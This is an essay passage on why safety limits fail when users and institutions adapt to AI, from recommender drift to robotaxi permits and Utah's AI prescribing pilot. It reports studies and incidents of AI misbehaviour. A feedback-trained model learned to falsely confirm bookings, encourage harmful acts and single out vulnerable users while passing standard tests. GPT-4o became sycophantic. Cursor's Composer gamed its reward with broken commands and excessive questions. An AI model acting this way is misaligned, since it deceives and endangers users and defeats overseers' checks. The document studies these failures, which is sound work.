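In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) studied a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users can find them elsewhere. In each round, the platform recommends a few items, and the user either clicks on one or ignores them all and picks from everything available, on or off the platform.

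The model describes a user's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a matching list, v. An item's score for the user is

s(v) = exp(v · u),

where v · u is large if the item suits the user. If the recommended items have a total score of S, the user clicks on one of them with probability S / (S + c). The constant c reflects how readily people ignore recommendations. Those who do ignore them pick any given item with a probability proportional to its score, so the probability of harm is

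(1 − click probability) × (harmful items' share of the total score).

The platform maximises the click probability minus λ times the probability of harm. A larger λ gives harm more weight.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 80% of recommended thrillers and 75% of recommended comedies. When she doesn't click, she picks an extremely violent film instead 20% of the time. Recommending thrillers leads to harm in 20% × 20% = 4% of rounds, and recommending comedies in 25% × 20% = 5%. Thrillers get more clicks and lead to less harm, so no value of λ would make the platform switch. Chee and colleagues proved that when tastes are fixed, the best policy is to recommend the highest-scoring items, whatever the value of λ. A company could therefore add a heavy penalty for harm to its objective without changing its recommendations.

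The result changes if tastes drift towards whatever people consume. In the model, a user's next profile is on average

β · u₀ + α · v + (1 − α − β) · u,

where u₀ is the user's inherent taste, v is the item just consumed and u is the current profile. The weight α sets how strongly an item attracts the user, and it can differ between harmful and harmless items. The weight β pulls the user back towards u₀.

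Suppose that when the viewer looks elsewhere, she picks a violent film 30% of the time after months of thrillers, but only 10% of the time after months of comedies. If her click rates stay the same, harm settles at 6% of rounds with thrillers and 2.5% with comedies. Comedies are now the better choice for any λ above about 1.4, even though she clicks on them less.

Chee and colleagues also proved that if the numbers describing the items are small enough, each policy has exactly one profile at which tastes stop changing, and tastes settle there from any starting point. The condition gets harder to meet as the number of items grows or as harmful items become more attractive. The researchers suggest shrinking v and enlarging u₀ by the same factor, which leaves the initial scores unchanged. But this also weakens the effect of each consumed item on later scores, so it amounts to assuming that users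 react less to what they consume.

A form of repeated retraining fails to handle drifting tastes here. The platform chooses the best recommendations for the user's current profile, waits for her tastes to settle, measures them again and repeats. After months of thrillers, it finds that the viewer picks a violent film 30% of the time. It calculates a harm rate of 6% for thrillers and 25% × 30% = 7.5% for comedies, so it keeps recommending thrillers. The figure for comedies is wrong because months of comedies would have brought the 30% down to 10%. Every step treats tastes as fixed, so λ never affects the choice. Chee and colleagues proved that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

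Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would move the point where tastes settle, and includes that effect when it improves the policy. They tested it on film ratings from the MovieLens data set, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on the film site IMDb rated it "severe" for, say, violence or profanity. For action films, the long-run results were:

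| Policy | Click probability | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for drifting tastes | 0.810 | 0.055 |
| Alternates between measuring tastes and optimising | 0.774 | 0.070 |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 0.778 | 0.071 |
| Recommends at random | 0.487 | 0.162 |

Accounting for drift reduced harm by about 23% compared with assuming fixed tastes, and also increased clicks. The method favoured films that users would come to like more and that had little in common with the harmful ones. For fantasy films, however, the alternating method did just as well on harm (0.034) and got slightly more clicks.

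The test involved no live users. The ratings supplied the initial tastes, and the model generated every later click and change of taste. Chee and colleagues explain that recorded data cannot show how a person would have reacted to films they never saw. A real platform would also miss the harm in this model, which happens off the platform. Its own records would show a satisfied viewer who clicks on four thrillers out of five.

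### Which changes in a person are safe?

Chee and colleagues could count harm using the labels on films. But often the worry is that the system changes the person, and a safety limit then requires some measure of how much change is acceptable.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) were concerned about recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period, because such systems can gain by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Their method first trains a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The model then simulates how users' preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

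The designers then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which are changes they have reason to trust. One candidate is no change. Another is the natural preference shift, which is how a person's preferences would have changed without the recommender. Nobody can observe that directly, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it with a recommender that shows items at random.

To measure the distance from a safe shift, they assign two values to everything the user consumed, one based on the preferences the user developed under the recommender and the other on those the user would otherwise have had. Suppose a man values each gambling video at 5 after a year on a video platform, but would have valued it at 1 after a year of random videos. The distance is 4 per video. Ordinary engagement figures would include only the 5.

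Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The table gives the total value of what users consumed, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
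| Maximises all three values over the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored best by the preferences people had after it changed them, but its recommendations were worth nothing by their original preferences. Adding the other two values to the objective reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted people's preferences somewhat.

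These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company could never see. When the researchers trained and judged recommenders with the learned forecasting model instead, it still ranked them correctly. But it overestimated the total for the engagement-maximising recommender, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, it estimated 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The forecast was much too favourable to the recommender that changed people's preferences most, which is the one a safety check most needs to detect. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, which real platforms may not always do.

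### The objection that people may want to change

A woman who comes to love opera through a music service could value each recording at 5, when she would otherwise have valued it at 1. Her distance from the natural shift is 4, the same as the gambler's, so the method penalises both equally.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no analysis of what caused a preference change can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones unless it includes what the user wants to become. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably thank a recipe app that brought this about. People also usually welcome changes that come from their own learning and experience, but object when somebody else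 engineers the same change without permission.

One suggestion is to ask users for consent. A system that could predict how a recommendation would affect someone's tastes could tell them beforehand, much as film classifications warn about content. It could also show users its estimate of what they like and let them correct it.

Carroll and colleagues have a partial answer. They treat a departure from the safe shifts as a reason to investigate, and they accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete. A platform could use natural shifts as the default and relax the penalty for users who ask for a particular change. But the opera lover did not know she could acquire a taste for opera, so she could not easily have asked for it in advance. The default also has a weakness, because a random feed favours whatever is most common in the catalogue, and a man trying to give up gambling may not want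 the tastes it would give him.

Consent also depends on the forecasts, which in the simulation were worst for the most manipulative recommender. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences first and their preferences afterwards, with full consent. Asking people before they use the system avoids this, because the system cannot yet have shaped their answers. But those answers can go out of date for good reasons. Ashton and Franklin mention that chronic illness can change what people want to want. If someone judges a change differently before and after it happens, more data will not settle which judgement the safety limit should follow.

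### Users who pull back

People may notice that a system is changing them and resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who clicks less after finding that their opinion has drifted too far. Opinions are numbers from −1 to 1. The user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and, if they clicked, the recommended content.

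For example, a user with no social contacts might have an original opinion of 0 on a platform that always recommends content at 1. Their opinion after a click is a weighted average, with weights of 0.4 on the original opinion, 0.2 on their latest opinion (which takes the place of the neighbours' opinions) and 0.4 on the content. If the user clicked every time, their opinion would settle at 0.5. But if they halve their probability of clicking whenever their opinion has drifted by 0.3 or more, every click halves the probability of the next, because a single click takes their opinion to at least 0.4. After five clicks the probability is about 3%, and between clicks their opinion falls back towards 0.

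Mollabagher and Naghizadeh proved that if constant clicking would shift a user's opinion further than the user tolerates, the probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. This result depends heavily on the rule they chose, which lets the user reduce clicking but never increase it again. Resistance also works less well when the user's friends keep clicking, because they pass on some of the platform's influence even after the user has stopped. Whether resisting is worthwhile depends on how much the user values the content compared with keeping their opinion. The evidence comes from a mathematical model and simulations, not observations of real users.

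If real people do behave this way, a platform's approval figures become harder to interpret, because the people most aware of the harm are the first to disappear from the data. Suppose half the users approve of 80% of what they see, and the other half, who dislike how the feed is changing them, approve of 40%. The average is 60%. Once the second group stops clicking, the average among the remaining users is 80%, although the feed is the same.

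### The GPT-4o update

Companies also train language models on people's approval. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If users' ratings are one of the signals, the model can raise its score by giving better answers or by giving answers that please users without being better.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

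OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account also describes what the checks before release had found:

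| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, comparing models on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Safety evaluations | Focused mostly on malicious users and included no test for sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had to choose between the expert testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the model. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ones. A good score could mean that the answers had improved or only that the model had become better at getting high ratings. The expert testers, by contrast, compared the model's behaviour with written principles.

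User approval had stopped being a valid safety signal here, but probably not because ChatGPT had changed its users. People whose tastes have not changed may still give a flattering answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI published no evidence about whether the update changed users' standards, and the update was in use for only a few days. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". That points to a slower effect, which a brief A/B test could not have measured either.

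Users' reactions were still useful after the release. OpenAI says two days of monitoring, including user feedback, made the problem clear. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how much worse the effect could be. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then collected a new batch.

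Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried:

- In therapy-like conversations, simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to give it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, which users could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- In conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later messages more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
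- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The conversations about trying something harmful come closest to a system changing the people who rate it, because the model's advice altered what users did, which in turn altered their ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, but argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users would respond in such ways.

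To test this, they made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everybody else appropriate advice. An average safety limit of 5% would miss this, because only 2% of conversations are harmful if the model harms every vulnerable user and nobody else. An inspector who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of finding no harmful ones. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

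One remedy is to avoid relying on the judgement of a person the system is influencing, as Carroll and colleagues did when they valued content by a user's earlier preferences. Williams and colleagues had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model was worse at recognising this as harmful. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the trained model's scores on the standard tests.

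The users' ratings came from language models following the researchers' prompts, so the experiment cannot show how often real people reward manipulation. It does show that a model trained with a simple method will learn to find and exploit such people if they exist. Extending conversations to as many as ten turns did not make the behaviour significantly worse, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

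### What later work found with real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested training on approval with users of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart to a message, which happens about once in 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions on at least a million prompts each:

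| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so goodbyes went with approval in the old data. Training therefore made the model end conversations more often, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn.

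The heart-predicting model had looked reliable before this. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts. In the new test, more predicted hearts still meant more real ones, but the link between hearts and useful answers weakened. Han and colleagues also found that hearts tended to conflict with safety, partly because people rarely reward a refusal even when refusing is right. They therefore recommend using the predictions to approve releases only together with other checks.

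In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects on users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated system rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe rating, for distorted beliefs, applied to fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who submitted feedback, conversations rated moderate or severe for any of the three harms received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

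The researchers also found people who seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. About 50 cases involved messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many of the senders regretted them at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Another 50 or so involved conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most of these users showed no regret and still held the belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people they suspected.

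Approval ratings can miss the harm to these two groups for different reasons. People who regret a message can report the harm, though perhaps only after they have rated the conversation. People who still hold a false belief see no harm to report. The more completely the conversation persuaded them, the higher they are likely to rate it, and collecting the ratings later would not correct this.

The study has important limits. Some of these users may have held their beliefs before they talked to Claude, and the researchers could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. Harmful potential also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed. Still, the higher ratings came from real users and match what Williams and colleagues had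 predicted from simulations.

### Coding assistants that learn from live use

OpenAI's update took days to release and withdraw. Some coding assistants learn from their users several times a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the code editor Cursor trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

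0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor deployed each new version to users and collected their responses, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers made the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps programmers, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but the higher acceptance rate does not mean they got 28% more useful code.

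*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against fixed tests. In an A/B comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

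Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Engineers corrected the reward in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will not be satisfied by a high score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Their argument depends mostly on that condition, and both cases of cheating arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. They also say they caught the excessive questions through monitoring, so that case does not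 show users exposing the problem.

Approval is probably a better signal for code than for personal advice, because code has to run and a programmer can test it. But approval can still rise as programmers come to trust the agent, even if the agent gets no better. Suppose 20 of every 100 edits are faulty, and programmers at first check every edit and remove the faulty ones. If they later check only half the edits, they remove 10, and the share of edits they keep rises from 80% to 90%. An A/B test can still show which of two versions is better, since programmers in both groups are likely to have relaxed in the same way. However, it cannot show the actual number of faults, which is what a safety limit applies to.

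Cursor's fixed tests offer some protection, because their results do not depend on how carefully anyone reads the code. Neither post reports whether programmers' checking habits changed. A five-hour cycle would be too short to show such a change. If a habit takes weeks to form, dozens of new versions could go out before it appeared in the data. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns, which would make feedback rarer but let people judge a finished result. Programmers would then have more code to check at once, and more reason to accept it without reading it.

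## What is different when an institution adapts?

When a hospital, a regulator or a rival company adapts, one decision can change the situation for everybody at once by altering the data the AI learns from, the limit it has to respect, or its permission to explore. Individual users, such as a viewer whose tastes drift or a programmer who stops checking code, change the AI's data a little at a time.

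In the delivery-robot example, n robots cause 2 + 0.1n near misses per 1,000 trips in the long run, so the town's limit of 10 allows 80 robots. If the town replaces residents' reports with street cameras that detect more of the near misses, the recorded rate rises even though the streets are no more dangerous. If the council lowers the limit from 10 to 6 after a robot injures a child, the largest safe fleet falls from 80 to 40. If the council suspends the company's permit instead, the company loses its service and its only source of data on how pedestrians behave around robots.

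Safe exploration methods usually treat the limit and the list of permitted actions as given. In principle, a drift bound can cover a moving limit, because lowering the limit by 4 has the same effect as raising the harm by 4. But a company that wanted to be ready for such a cut in any week could never use more than 40 robots, half of what the present rule allows. If it used 80 and the cut came without notice, no fleet size would comply at first. Pedestrians would still be used to 80 robots, so the rate with n robots would start at 6.8 + 0.04n, which is always above the new limit of 6.

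Institutions often change late and in jumps for ordinary reasons. A council meets once a month, a regulator needs evidence before it acts, and a hospital changes a protocol for all its patients on the same date. Pressure can build for months while the rules stay the same. A company that used its own records from those months to estimate the council's sensitivity would get zero. An election, a lawsuit or another company's accident may cause the eventual change, and none of these appears in the robots' data.

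Economists call the underlying problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that it is naive to predict the effects of a new policy entirely from historical data, because the relationships in that data depend on how people made decisions under the old policy. In a standard example, past records suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once firms and workers expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. The usual remedy is to model what the decision-makers want and what constrains them. For an AI company, that means studying a regulator's legal powers and duties as well as its past behaviour.

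### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

Hospitals use prediction models to decide who receives a treatment, and those decisions change the outcomes by which they later judge the models. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from cancer care to show that this can harm patients while the model appears to work well. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a medical centre wants to give it to fewer dying patients. It predicts each patient's chance of surviving six months from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the treatment for those with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

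Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and has always given all of them radiotherapy. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for those with slow-growing ones.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
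| Treat everybody | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC measures how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model's AUC rises because the survivors and the patients who died now differ more.

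A helpful policy can also lower the AUC. With the same numbers, if the centre had at first treated nobody and then used the model to give radiotherapy to the patients with the worst prospects, it would have saved 20 lives, but the AUC would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might withdraw the helpful one.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients now survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 30%, the centre keeps withholding radiotherapy, and 30% survive, so the model is calibrated and performatively stable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it for treatment decisions has not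 changed any patient's expected outcome, so staying calibrated is not evidence that a model helps.

The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, AUC also rose under some harmful policies, sometimes by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that monitoring guidance from American and European drug regulators focused on predictive performance. They recommend tracking changes in treatment and patient outcomes instead.

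A safe exploration method that used accuracy as its constraint would certify the harmful policy. Survival would be a better constraint, but it changes abruptly as the treatment cutoff rises. The first model predicts a 50% chance of survival for every patient with a fast-growing tumour. Moving the cutoff from 49% to 51% therefore takes radiotherapy away from all 100 of these patients, and the number of survivors falls from 120 to 100. Tests at cutoffs of 40%, 45% and 49% would show no change in survival.

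### How Cruise lost its permits

Permission to explore can also disappear in a single step. Robotaxis, including those run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, gained full access to San Francisco in August 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023). On 2 October, another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

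California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) described these events in an order suspending Cruise's permit for driverless testing. One main ground was that the second manoeuvre suggested the cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian. The other was that Cruise had failed to disclose that manoeuvre when it met officials on 3 October, and had shown them video that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the second manoeuvre from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shared the material promptly.

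On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment, meaning public service. The suspension took effect immediately, had no fixed length, and left Cruise free to test cars with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended testing permit, and requesting a hearing would not pause the order. Cruise then stopped its robotaxi service across the United States.

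Cruise's suspension differs in several ways from the gradual reactions that most of the theory assumes. Cruise kept all of its permission for 22 days after the accident, then lost most of it at once. The accident involved a car on the deployment permit, but the department also suspended driverless testing, where nothing had gone wrong, because it reasoned that test cars might behave the same way. Part of the reason for the suspension was what Cruise's employees did in a meeting, which a learning system could not have predicted even with perfect records of every trip.

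To get the testing permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The order set no numerical standard, so the company could not calculate a margin as it might with a known limit. It could keep learning from trips with safety drivers, but a human at the wheel might have prevented the manoeuvre that worried the department, so data from those trips are weak evidence about how the cars behave alone.

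Satisfying the department would not have settled the matter either. San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu pointed out in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the California Public Utilities Commission had overlapping authority over these vehicles. The city had already asked the commission to impose safety requirements before allowing robotaxis to expand, and Chiu again called on it to reverse the expansion.

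### Waymo and the school buses

Federal regulators have moved in smaller steps against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars would stop for a bus, or begin to, and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

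The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were arriving and leaving. The director of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that all of them had received an update by 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered almost nine million miles between the start of the investigation and the end of the update.

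The law on passing school buses did not change during this time, but the regulators began to enforce it as a separate limit. Waymo's chief safety officer told Axios that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A company whose only limit on exploration was its number of injury crashes could stay well within that limit and still be investigated for a particular kind of violation.

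Federal investigations continued after the update. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is looking into further incidents in Austin in January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. If later software has solved the problem, the regulator is now responding to versions that Waymo no longer uses. A company that looked only at its current violation rate would not have expected an inquiry in November.

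Waymo has also restricted its own operations while it works on other defects. Its software could drive cars into standing water on fast roads, so the company tightened its weather restrictions. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had this interim change by 20 April 2026. According to another NHTSA recall notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving until a permanent fix was ready because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. In safe-exploration terms, the company removed some actions from its safe set and kept using the rest. This harms the company much less than losing a permit would, but it works only if the company knows which conditions are dangerous.

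### Utah's staged permission for AI prescribing

The state of Utah decides in advance how an AI can earn more freedom. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time. In 2026, it let the company Nolla Health use an AI to issue first prescriptions for creams and other topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

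| Stage | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample of prescriptions weekly |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* give different details for such pilots. At first, two physicians check each prescription. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, and the monthly sample includes at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.

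If 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. If 500 contain none, that limit falls to 0.6%. Both calculations assume that earlier and later patients are exchangeable, but patients have reasons to change what they report. Fybish and Susnjak mention that someone leaving hospital might exaggerate their symptoms to qualify for extra follow-up care. An acne patient might instead conceal a condition that rules out the treatment.

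Suppose 1 in 100 patients does this at first, and 5 in 100 once advice on which answers to give has spread online. If the physicians see only the answers that the AI saw, they will keep agreeing with it just as often. Nolla reports that clinicians accepted more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. That rate is useful evidence about the AI's judgement, but it could stay the same while the share of unsuitable prescriptions rose fivefold.

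The physicians may also come to trust the AI and check its work less carefully, as programmers may with a coding agent. They would then agree with it more often even if it had not improved. In the later stages, physicians review prescriptions only after patients have received them, so they can no longer stop an error beforehand. The early results are therefore good evidence about similar patients under equally careful review, but weaker evidence about the stage they are meant to justify.

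In an earlier Utah pilot, the office dealt with part of this problem. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were originally going to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The office later required 250 checked prescriptions for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4% of renewals could have moved to lighter review after about ten of its prescriptions were checked. The office also removed two drugs from the list. These changes make the evidence more representative across drugs, but not across time.

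About three months into that pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely. That conclusion may not continue to hold, because users may behave differently depending on what they learn about the system.

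Permission in Utah also depends on more than one institution. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement. The state refused the next day, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gave as the main reason that a physician was still approving every renewal. That reason will no longer apply in the pilot's later phases, so the same objection could succeed then. The federal government could also intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and that it is unclear whether Nolla's system needs federal approval as a medical device.

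### Rivals that are also exploring

Competing companies react to each other without any legal authority, and some now set prices with software that learns. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, even though the market was unusually simple.

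In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found signs of a similar effect among German petrol stations. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. This fits the simulations, although the data cannot show what the programs had learned. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices in simulated markets. Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

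Safe exploration is difficult here because each company's constraint depends on what the others are trying. Suppose a petrol station loses 5% of its customers for each cent it charges above its rival's price, and the owner will accept losing at most 10%. If both stations start at the same price, raising the price by 2 cents is safe. But if the rival tests a 1-cent cut on the same day, the gap is 3 cents and the station loses 15%. To guarantee that it stays within its limit, the station has to subtract the rival's largest possible cut from the 2-cent increase. If the rival might cut by 2 cents, the station cannot raise its price at all.

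The machines that Tokmak and colleagues studied avoided much of this trouble because they ran the same cautious algorithm on a common schedule. Competing companies that agreed on when to test which prices would risk breaking competition law. Price tests can also be misleading. If the rival's software punishes every price cut, a station will find lower prices unprofitable and abandon them, even though they might have done well against a rival that didn't react. Both stations could end up with high prices while staying within their own limits on lost customers, because neither limit covers what drivers pay.

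### Making the reaction easier to predict

Staged permission replaces one large change with several smaller ones whose conditions the company knows beforehand. Utah also has agreed triggers: after a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, autonomous prescribing stops, and full physician review resumes. A pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance. A company can prepare for these events, for example by keeping enough physicians available, whereas Cruise had no comparable list of conditions.

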